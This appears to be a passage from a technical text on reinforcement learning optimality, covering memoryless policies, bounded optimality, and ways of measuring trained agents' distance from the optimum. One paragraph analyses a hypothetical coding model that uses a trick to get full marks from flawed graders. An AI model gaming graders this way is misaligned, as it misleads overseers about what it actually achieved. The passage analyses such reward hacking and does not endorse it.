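Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example with three positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The actions "left" and "right" work normally in the first and third positions, except that a wall blocks "left" in the first. In the middle position, their effects are reversed. All three positions look the same to the agent, so a memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, is described by a single number p, the probability of choosing "right."

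Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected returns from the three positions.

1. From the first position, v₁ = −1 + p·v₂ + (1−p)·v₁, so v₁ = v₂ − 1/p.
2. From the middle one, v₂ = −1 + p·v₁ + (1−p)·v₃. Substituting for v₁ gives v₂ = v₃ − 2/(1−p).
3. From the third, v₃ = −1 + (1−p)·v₂. Substituting for v₂ gives v₃ = −3/p.
4. Adding these up, the return from the start is v₁ = −4/p − 2/(1−p).

The return is highest when (1−p)/p = 1/√2, which gives p ≈ 0.59.

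| Policy | Return from the start |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | Never reaches the goal |
| "Left" with 10% random actions (p = 0.05) | −82 |
| "Right" with 10% random actions (p = 0.95) | −44 |
| Coin flip (p = 0.5) | −12 |
| Best memoryless policy (p ≈ 0.59) | −11.7 |
| Sees which position it is in | −3 |

The best memoryless policy has to be random, whereas π* always takes the same action in each position. Even right next to the goal, the memoryless agent steps away 41% of the time. No memoryless policy does better, though someone who watched only that step might conclude that the agent doesn't care about the goal.

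The training method narrows the class of available policies further. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random moves, cannot choose "right" 59% of the time, so its return is either −44 or −82. REINFORCE adjusts the probability directly, and in the textbook's simulations it approaches the best memoryless return with a good step size.

A small amount of memory removes the problem. An agent that starts with "right" and then always does the opposite of its last action reaches the goal in three steps without observing its position.

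### What hidden information costs

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that being unable to tell just two states apart can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, the two states look the same to the agent. Action A gives a reward of R in the first state and moves the agent to the second, where A gives −R and the agent stays. Action B gives R in the second state and moves the agent back to the first, where B gives −R and the agent stays. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state can get a return of 10, and one that alternates between A and B gets at least 8. An agent that picks at random gets 0 on average, and one that always repeats the same action gets at most −8. All these returns are proportional to R.

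Singh and colleagues also proved that Q-learning still converges in tasks like this if the agent explores with a fixed policy that tries every action, but the limit depends on that policy. If it chooses A and B equally often, each action gives a reward of R half the time and −R the other half, so both table entries converge to 0. An agent that acts on this table and always breaks the tie the same way gets −8 or less, which is worse than choosing at random.

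Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, according to a proof by Michael Littman cited in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case quickly. The paper adds that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many tasks with hidden information. The alternative is to estimate the hidden state from past observations. Williams and Singh's *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* describes this as notoriously computationally intensive.

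Hidden information can also remove an exploit from the best available policy. Suppose a coding model solves problems honestly 60% of the time, and 10% of graders have a flaw that lets a certain trick get full marks. On each problem, the model must choose between an honest attempt and the trick. If it can see which graders are flawed, the best policy uses the trick on those and averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. If all graders look the same, honest work averages 0.6 and the trick only 0.1, so the best policy never uses the trick. A difference of only 0.04 in average score therefore separates a policy that cheats whenever it can from one that never cheats. Giving the model a tool that reads the grader's code would enlarge its policy class and change which policy is best.

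### Estimating the best return in the class

An evaluator can estimate how much of the gap comes from the agent's limits:

1. List everything the agent can use when it acts: its observations, its memory, its network and the time it has to compute.
2. Look for situations that need different actions but look the same to the agent.
3. Search the class by some means other than the original training, such as teaching the same network to imitate a stronger agent. The best return found this way is a lower bound on the best return in the class.
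4. Train an agent with more memory or information on the same task. If it does much better than anything found in step 3, the limits are probably costly.

Step 3 can show that training failed, but not that it succeeded. In the Tetris example from the section on approximate values, random search over the same board features far outscored approximate policy iteration, so the features were not limiting the scores. If the search finds nothing better, a better policy may still exist, because the search may have failed for the same reasons as the training. A limited policy class can also change which policy is best under a KL penalty, as it did for Dymetman's small network, which collapsed onto a few repeated answers.

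### Whether a best representable policy exists

With a table and discounting, π* has the highest value in every state. A limited policy class may contain no single policy that is best in every state. For example, if the robot with the trash has no memory and cannot see where it is, then at γ = 0.85 "always left" is worth 1 from the position beside the bin and 0.05 from the position beside the button. "Always right" is worth 0.46 and 10 from the same positions, so neither policy is better in both.

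In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to the idea of an optimal policy for agents that use a network instead of a table. They consider continuing tasks, which have no episodes, such as controlling the temperature of a data center. A policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. But when the agent uses a network, most pairs of policies will each be better in some states and worse in others, so there is usually no best representable policy under this definition.

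The objection does not apply to tasks with episodes, as Naik and colleagues say, because the return per episode ranks all policies. For the robot, the ranking depends on where episodes start. If every episode starts beside the bin, "always left" is the better of the two policies. If episodes start equally often in all 20 positions, "always right" has the higher return, 3.20 against 0.32. Developers usually train language models on a set of prompts, which fixes the starting points in the same way. The best policy these models can represent is therefore well defined, though it depends on the mix of prompts.

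For a continuing task, there are several ways to turn the values of all the states into one number:

- **Weight the states by how often the agent starts in them.** This gives a definite objective, but Naik and colleagues reject it because a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again.
- **Weight the states by how often the policy visits them.** Each reward then counts in full in the return from the step before it, γ times in the return from the step before that, and so on. Its total weight is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the same for every reward. The ranking of policies is therefore the ranking by average reward per step, and the discount factor has no effect on it. Singh and colleagues had proved this in 1994.
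- **Move γ toward 1.** Above some critical value of γ, the discounted optimum also has the highest average reward. But the critical value depends on the environment, which the designers don't know in advance, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

Naik and colleagues recommend maximizing average reward, which always has a best representable policy, but an agent trained with an ordinary discounted method may not find that policy. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 on the fifth step. If both lead back to the same choice after five steps, the second action yields twice as much reward per step, but Q-learning learns to choose the first whenever 2γ⁴ is less than 1, or γ is below about 0.84. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar example with a threshold of about 0.80, and it cites a result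 by Anton Schwartz that no fixed γ below 1 is high enough for every task.

Discounting can even make an agent avoid its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a row of six positions with the goal at one end. Walking to the goal from the far end costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, and staying at the far end costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking has a discounted cost of 11.4 and staying has a discounted cost of 10. The optimal policy is therefore to stay, even though the undiscounted cost is 15 for walking and infinite for staying.

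The objection therefore matters little for a language model that answers separate prompts, but it matters more for an agent that works for months without a reset. Naik and colleagues argue that tasks with extremely long episodes are episodic in name only. For such tasks, "the optimal policy" has no definite meaning until the objective specifies how to weight the states.

### Optimal programs instead of optimal actions

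Computing an action also takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that a program guaranteed to find the right chess move can still be useless, because it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best way to think about each move doesn't solve this, since that choice also takes time.

They propose a different standard, bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, E an environment and V(l, M, E) the value achieved when program l runs on M in E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

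the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

Because the comparison is between whole programs, it accounts for the time they spend computing. If the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one meets this standard, even though there may be no program that takes the ideal action at every moment.

Suppose that the robot with the trash stands still while it computes, and that one sweep of value iteration takes as long as one step. With γ at 0.9 again, its options are:

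| Program | Return |
|---|---|
| Run 20 sweeps of value iteration, then walk to the button | 0.16 |
| Go left to the bin | 1 |
| Go right until something happens | 1.35 |

The best program contains no values or rewards. It works because a person or a training process has already found which action earns the most reward. The program that calculates this for itself earns the least reward.

Limits can also change which behavior is best. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect in every round. But if each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and that number is less than exponential in the number of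 rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate.

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a class of simple machines that work under time pressure, using automated mail sorting as the example. They expect that the best procedure for complex agents may be "neither elegant nor illuminating." Nobody can compute the bounded-optimal program for a large neural network, so an evaluator can use bounded optimality to reject bad predictions about the optimum but can seldom use it to make a precise one.

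### Agents smaller than their world

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, prove a convergence result for an agent that compresses its history into one of a limited number of internal states, updates that state after each observation, and runs a form of Q-learning on the states. The time the agent needs to approach its long-run performance depends on the number of internal states and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent, but not on the complexity of the environment, which can be arbitrarily high. The agent's eventual loss per step is at most a constant times the distortion, which measures the error from predicting optimal values with internal states instead of full histories.

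In one simulation, an agent runs a service station and remembers only whether a customer is present. Each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per time step and finishes within one step, while slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 on each step. New customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The best policy is to always serve fast, which earns $0.50 per step.

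Two simpler agents never switch away from slow service. One assumes that the arrival rate is fixed. The other tries a little fast service and checks whether profit rises, much as policy-gradient methods do. Occasional fast service adds cost but hardly improves the station's reputation, because one slow case among the last twelve customers spoils it. Even if the agent used fast service half the time, the last twelve customers would all have finished in one step only about 3% of the time. Dong and colleagues' Q-learning agent eventually learns to do better, although its memory does not record reputation, which is what makes fast service profitable.

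Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is bigger than any agent in it. An agent may then do best to keep adapting, because it lacks the capacity to store one fixed solution. For example, suppose an agent has room for 10 rules in a world with 100 situations, each of which lasts 1,000 steps before another replaces it. With a fixed set of rules, it acts correctly about 10% of the time. If it can learn a new rule in 50 steps and discard an old one, it acts correctly about 95% of the time. A theorem about convergence to a fixed policy describes the agent with fixed rules, which performs worse in this example.

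Saurabh Kumar and colleagues tried to make the big world hypothesis precise by limiting how much information the agent may store, but the limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids an explicit limit by treating the agent as a finite computation that runs inside its environment, like a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. Such an agent is always smaller than its world, and there is always some behavior it is incapable of.

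They give the agent an objective called interactivity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behavior, minus the length of the shortest program that produces it from a record of past behavior. High interactivity therefore requires behavior that is complex but predictable from experience. They prove that an agent seeking interactivity is limited by its capacity and becomes suboptimal if it stops learning. The result about stopping follows almost directly from the objective, since their practical measure of interactivity is zero once the agent's predictions stop changing. An agent that maximizes ordinary reward may lose nothing by stopping. The theorem therefore gives a precise example of a big world but doesn't prove that reward-based tasks are like it.

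### Many rules or one goal

Limited capacity can support either side of the argument about reward-seeking. On one side, a limited agent may do best with rules of thumb that don't refer to reward, like the robot that goes right. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that evolution produced something similar. They cite Herbert Simon's view that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimize. A bacterium has separate drives to keep temperature, acidity and food within limits rather than to maximize any of them. They also cite experiments by Zack Dulberg and colleagues in which agents with several competing "selves" outperformed agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments.

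Rules take up space, so an agent that faces thousands of kinds of task may not have room for a rule for each, but may have room for one goal and a general method of pursuing it. For example, an agent might be able to store either 60 rules that each handle one task perfectly, or one general method that earns 80% of the best return on every task.

- With 50 equally common tasks, the rules earn 100% and are better.
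- With 75 tasks, the two are equal, since 60/75 is 80%.
- With 1,000 tasks, the rules earn 6%, and the general method is far better.
- With 1,000 tasks of which the commonest 60 make up 90% of episodes, the rules earn 90% and are better again.

Whether the best policy the agent can represent uses stored rules or a general method depends on how varied the tasks are compared with the agent's capacity, how much of the reward comes from common tasks, and how much time the agent has to work out an answer. A frequently changing world also favors the general method, because stored rules go out of date. An evaluator can look for signs of either design by giving the agent extra time to think, which should help a general method much more than stored rules. Stored rules should also fail more often on rare tasks, and on familiar tasks that the evaluator has altered so that the usual response no longer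 works.

Pretraining gives a language model most of what the general method requires, since the model can interpret instructions and plan in words before reinforcement learning starts. A model trained on many kinds of task is therefore more likely to learn a general goal than a small network trained on one game. But that goal could be reward, a high score from the grader or doing what the user asked. All three are simple enough for the model to represent, and if they led to the same actions throughout training, its capacity doesn't make one more likely than the others.

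## Measure how far trained agents are from optimal

An evaluator can tell whether training came close to the optimum, without relying on theory, by comparing the agent's measured return with the optimal return. The optimal return is hard to find, but researchers have found it, or a substitute for it, in five ways. From strongest to weakest, they solve the environment exactly, check individual moves against a perfect player, train an adversary, look up the agent's own best episodes, or extrapolate its training curve.

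### Solve the environment exactly

If a computer can list every state of an environment, it can compute the highest possible return, and subtracting the trained policy's return from that gives the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for 155 deterministic benchmark environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the video game benchmark Procgen and 33 MiniGrid mazes. To keep the lists of states manageable, they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, but some environments still had tens of millions of states. They then trained PPO and DQN in each environment for 5 million steps.

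PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of 155 environments, DQN in 117, and at least one of the two in 119. These counts don't show the size of the gaps, because a policy that misses the optimum by a single point counts as a failure.

Success depended strongly on whether it is optimal, in every state, to choose the action with the highest average return when all later actions in the episode are completely random. This was true in 104 of the 155 environments.

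| Is it optimal to act on the averages from random play? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of those without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues generalize the property into a number that they call the effective horizon. (It is not the same as 1/(1−γ), which usually has that name.) They define it with a simple algorithm:

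1. From the current position, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, finish the episode with random moves. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Commit to the first action of the best sequence, then repeat from the next position.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, the algorithm takes T² × A^k × m steps, which equals T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H with which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

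In the corridor, H depends heavily on discounting. With no discounting and no limit on episode length, a robot that steps right and then moves at random earns 1.86 on average, because it sometimes reaches the button. This is more than it would get from the bin, so the algorithm only needs to look one step ahead. A few hundred random walks per action make the averages reliable, which gives an H of about 9. With γ at 0.9, the same robot earns only 0.39. Even if it takes 19 planned steps toward the button before moving at random, it earns only 0.94, which is less than it would get from the bin. The algorithm therefore has to plan the whole walk, and H is about 20.

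H is about as large as T in an environment that rewards only one exact sequence of actions. H is small if every correct action earns a reward, even if the rewards all arrive at the end of the episode, because random play still collects some of them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved this 50-step version within 1.5 million steps, although the worst-case formula gives 10²⁵ steps.

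Across the environments where PPO succeeded, the steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the steps PPO needed. The best earlier bound reached 0.69. The number of steps DQN needed predicted PPO's about as well as H did, with a correlation of 0.77. H also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would find an optimal policy within 5 million steps. It was worse at predicting how much training would speed up with extra rewards for progress, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

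Computing H requires the full list of states, so H is more useful for explaining past results than for predicting new ones. The 95 successes don't show that PPO generalizes well, because an agent can play a deterministic game with a fixed start optimally by memorizing one sequence of actions. PPO might also succeed in some of the 60 failed cases with more training, since 5 million steps is a short run.

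### Check moves against a perfect player

Some games have too many states to list, but a solver can still find the best moves in any given position, as computers have done for Connect Four. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used a solver to check AlphaZero-type agents, which combine a neural network with a tree search and learn by playing against themselves.

Their other game was Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues also trained a second version of each agent with an extra term in its objective that pushed the network toward the solver's best moves. They did not change the search or the self-play. For each agent, they checked 60 complete games of self-play from three training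 runs.

| Game | Standard agent: best moves | Standard agent: flawless games | With solver's help: best moves | With solver's help: flawless games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The absence of flawless Connect Four games adds little information beyond the 78.5% accuracy. Games lasted about 36 moves, so if errors were independent, an agent with that accuracy would play a flawless game about once in 6,000 games. Even at 95% accuracy, only 16% of games would be flawless.

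In Chomp, the same network with the same search played perfectly on the 10 × 11 board once the solver supplied the right moves during training. The standard agent's poor result therefore came from its training, not from a limit of its policy class. Kong and colleagues suggest that self-play gave it misleading feedback. In Connect Four, a player in a theoretically lost position still won 14% of the time because the opponent missed the winning line, and training then treated the lost position as good.

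On square Chomp boards, the standard agent made the best move on every winning turn of the sample games. Square boards, unlike rectangular ones, have an easy winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirror the opponent's moves.

The agent that played 60 flawless games from the starting position on the 10 × 11 board found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions that Kong and colleagues reached by random moves.

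These training runs were very small, with 14,000 games of self-play for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board, so the study shows only how far a small run can be from perfect play. The Connect Four solver also prefers faster wins, so a slower winning move counts as an error even though it is just as good if the reward is simply for winning.

Earlier studies of chess avoided this problem by counting a move as a mistake only if it changed the result of the game under perfect play. Databases called endgame tablebases give that result for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, on positions with three and four pieces. These are its mistakes in the 4.7 million positions where each side has a king and a pawn:

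| Network | Without search | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 474,896 | 41,763 |
| Strong | 20,884 | 423 |

Training reduced the mistakes 23-fold, and search reduced the strong network's mistakes another 49-fold. But a small search sometimes made the play worse. In one position the network alone chose a winning move, a search of up to 1,600 simulations switched to a move that only drew, and a search of 2,700 simulations switched back. The network also made more mistakes in kinds of positions that were rare in the tablebase.

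*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, extended the test to some five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish, the other leading chess program, made mistakes in 1.47% and 1.67%. In the hardest of these endgames, where a king, bishop and knight face a king and pawn, Leela's rate was about 3.5%. Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes. Error rates also depend on the version of the program. For winning positions with a king and a pawn on each side, Sadmine and colleagues measured 1.82% for Leela, while Haque and colleagues had measured 0.44% with a different network.

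These rates also weight all legal positions equally. Most of those positions never occur in serious games, so an agent with a 1% error rate across all of them could have a higher or lower rate in real play.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, did a similar test in Go, for which solvers exist only in special cases. They used 22 endgame puzzles in which White wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so any real mistake loses the game. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, found a winning move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% when it examined 100 positions per move. As the search grew to about 100,000 positions, its success rate rose further at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with a small search but preferred a losing one after a longer search, because it rated the winning and losing moves almost equally.

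KataGo did much better on easier positions from the later stages of such puzzles, choosing a winning move in 98% of them with a search of 100 positions. But to win a game, it has to choose many such moves in a row. When it searched 500 positions and played against the solver, it kept its winning position to the end in 90.8% of games.

### Train an adversary

In a two-player game, the return depends on the opponent. A program that beats every human may still lose to an opponent that has learned its weaknesses. Researchers can look for such weaknesses by keeping the program fixed and training a second agent solely to beat it.

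*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo with a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to defend it in time. According to Husna and Müller, the paper's adversaries won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% against KataGo with some search. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

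An agent's win rate against an adversary gives a lower bound on its gap from optimal play. Go has no draws under the usual half-point scoring, so one color has a winning strategy, and a perfect player who plays each color equally often wins at least half of its games against anyone. If KataGo wins 3% of its games against an adversary under the same scoring and color split, its win rate against that adversary is at least 47 percentage points below a perfect player's.

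KataGo's developer responded by training it on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested each new version by retraining the adversary against it. The retrained adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network, which examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added positions from newer attacks to the training data. Another retrained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, which examined 65,536 positions per move. By the calculation above, that network was at least 6 percentage points short of perfect play against this opponent. A human player can easily respond correctly to the ring shapes used in the new attacks.

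The defenses therefore made the attack less effective but did not remove the weakness. These tests are from mid-2024, so finding out whether a current Go program is still vulnerable would require attacking it again. A failed attack is weak evidence of near-optimal play, because the attacker may have stopped too early. A successful attack is strong evidence of a gap in games against that attacker, but KataGo is still far better than any human against ordinary opponents.

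This gap was invisible in KataGo's ordinary training return because its self-play games seldom reached the positions that the adversary aims for.

### Compare the policy with its own best experience

If no solver or adversary is available, an evaluator can compare the trained policy with the agent's best episodes from training. Berseth compares the policy's average return with that of the best 5% of episodes the agent ever produced. A second version uses the best 5% of the agent's recent episodes, which it may still be learning from.

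Berseth compared the policies trained by PPO and DQN with the best experience the agents produced, using four random seeds on tasks that included Atari games, smaller versions called MinAtar, and simulated robots. The best experience was generally two to three times better than the trained policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are hard to find, DQN's policy scored close to zero although the agent had produced many good episodes. On HalfCheetah, an easy simulated robot task, there was almost no difference.

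Berseth concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents often find good experience but fail to learn from it. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states increased the policies' reward, but it also widened the gap between that reward and the reward from the best experience. In many tasks, longer training did not reduce the gap.

Lucky episodes bias this measure upward. Suppose a policy's returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. The best 5% of its episodes average 203, about twice the policy's mean. But the policy may already be optimal if the variation comes from chance events in the environment, which no agent could learn to repeat.

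Berseth checked for this bias in deterministic games by replaying the best sequence of actions the agent had ever taken. A replay in such a game gives the same return every time, so some policy can earn it. The replayed episode scored higher than the average of the best 5%, and both scored well above the trained policy, so the gap is real at least in these games.

Part of the gap comes from how the agents explore. DQN's occasional random moves knocked it off good paths in MinAtar's Breakout and Space Invaders. Without them, the policy did well, and in Breakout it came close to the best 5% of episodes. An evaluator should therefore test the policy as its developers will use it. In a game with chance events, the evaluator can also run the finished policy many times and compare the best 5% of those episodes with the best training episodes. If the training episodes still score higher, the difference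 is better evidence of a missed opportunity.

The measure can also underestimate the gap, because it covers only what the agent has tried. If a corridor robot has only ever gone to the bin, its best experience and its average are both 1, so its measured gap is zero, but its true gap is 0.35.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to compare one answer with the best of several. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used GRPO to train some of them on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if all its moves were correct and 0 otherwise. More reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of test puzzles solved in a single attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes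 lowered it slightly.

Reinforcement learning thus narrowed the gap between these models and their own best answers, mainly by making good answers more frequent. Luck matters less in fixed puzzles than in games with chance events, because a correct answer to a fixed puzzle is correct every time. But a lucky guess on one puzzle doesn't help a model solve others.

### Fit a ceiling to the training curve

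The weakest method uses only the agent's scores during training. These scores usually rise quickly and then level off, so an evaluator can fit a curve to them and estimate the level they are approaching.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for language models in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, using methods related to GRPO and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate, which is the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Their formula for the pass rate after an amount of computation C is

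R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The formula, fitted to the first half of the longest run (100,000 GPU-hours), accurately predicted the rest. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, with C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and B of 1.70. By the formula, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. Reaching 99% would take about 163,000.

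The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for language model pretraining, to the same run. Using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 100%, which implies that the model would solve every problem with enough training. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling fell to 74%.

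Even a correct ceiling is not the optimum. It is the limit of one training recipe, and a different recipe can have a higher one. Khatri and colleagues found these ceilings:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 61% | 64.5% |
| A much larger model | 61% | 71% |

Three repeated runs give an estimated error margin of 2 percentage points, so all of these differences are larger than chance would explain. The more precise arithmetic left the architecture unchanged, so the earlier plateau at 52% was at least 9 points below what the model could achieve. The other two changes enlarged the policy class, because a longer answer allows more computation and a larger model can represent more policies.

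Some runs have no stable ceiling. A GRPO-based recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues also found that a recipe with fast early progress can end up below a slower one, so the run that looks best at small scale may not be best at large scale.

Shen and colleagues tried to fit the same formula to their chess models, but they could identify the ceiling reliably only when a run was long enough to level off. Most of their runs were too short, and only the model with 20 million parameters provided enough data. For the other models, they fitted a straight line in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score.

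A small example shows the problem. Suppose two models start at a pass rate of zero and B is 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 6,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 100% and a C_mid of 10,000:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| 100,000 | 56.6% | 90.9% |

After 2,000 GPU-hours, the scores differ by less than 2 percentage points, which is within the error margin that Khatri and colleagues report. An evaluator with only the early part of the curve could not tell whether the model would eventually solve about half of the problems or almost all of them.

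The chess results also suggest one reason training levels off. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Someone who expects trained agents to approach the optimum can cite the trends in these studies, which support the reply by Bengio and colleagues that more resources bring better approximations. Leela made far fewer mistakes after more training and with more search. The larger language model had a higher ceiling than the smaller one, and Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster under reinforcement learning.

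The Go results limit this argument. More search did not reliably fix KataGo's endgame mistakes, and searching ten million positions per move did not protect it from the cyclic attack. More resources reduced errors most in common positions, and much less in positions where KataGo's estimates were systematically wrong, which neither human opponents nor self-play had exposed.

### Scores close to 100%

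By late 2026, the best language models score close to 100% on several tests that were hard a year earlier. No policy can score above 100% on such a test, so a model that scores 97% is at most 3 points below the optimum. A bounded test is therefore a simple way to show that a gap is small. This method doesn't work for tasks without a known maximum, such as earning trading profits or making a program run as fast as possible.

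A test score is also not the training reward, for three reasons.

The convergence theorems are about the return on the training tasks, but Khatri and colleagues deliberately measured pass rates on problems outside the training set. A model can do better on problems it has trained on many times.

A model's reward can differ from its pass rate on a test. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues reduced the reward for correct answers longer than 12,000 tokens. A correct answer of 13,000 tokens earned 0.5 instead of 1 but still counted as fully correct in the pass rate. A model that always gave such answers would have a perfect pass rate and half the maximum reward.

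The training and test graders can also differ. If the training grader accepts some wrong answers, a model can earn a high training reward by exploiting it and still score badly on a test with a careful grader. A model that solves every problem honestly can score 100% on the test but miss some of the reward available in training, for example if the training grader also rewarded longer explanations or a flattering tone. To find the suboptimality gap, an evaluator therefore needs the reward as the training code computed it on the training tasks, and an estimate of the highest reward available on those tasks.

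## Judge what near-optimal behavior says about motivation

Suppose the measurements show that an agent earns almost all the reward available. The fourth link is the claim that reward motivates such an agent. To test it, an evaluator has to keep three properties apart:

- An agent behaves optimally if its actions earn the highest expected return.
- It represents reward if something inside it stands for reward or predicts it, as the entries in a value table do.
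- It values reward terminally if it pursues reward for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

An agent can behave optimally without representing reward, and it can represent reward without valuing it.

### Optimal behavior without a representation of reward

In earlier examples, a corridor robot that always goes right and a player that repeats a fixed list of button presses in a deterministic game were both optimal without any representation of reward.

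Environments with chance events require more, because the best action depends on what has happened. A table of the best action in every situation is still enough to act optimally, and it doesn't have to record why each action is best.

### Many reward functions fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains an agent's behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a usable reward function, but the selection is not evidence that the agent has that goal.

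A year earlier, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell had described a large family of changes to the reward that never change the optimal policy. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for the end of the episode, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over an episode, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

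Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on what the agent does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

In the corridor, suppose that Φ is the optimal value of each position:

| Move | Original reward | Changed reward |
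|---|---|---|
| From the start, go to the bin | 1 | −0.35 |
| From the start, step right | 0 | 0 |
| One step to the right of the start, step back left | 0 | −0.285 |
| Press the button | 10 | 0 |

The same robot is optimal under both reward functions, but under the changed one the button gives no reward and the robot only has to avoid wrong turns.

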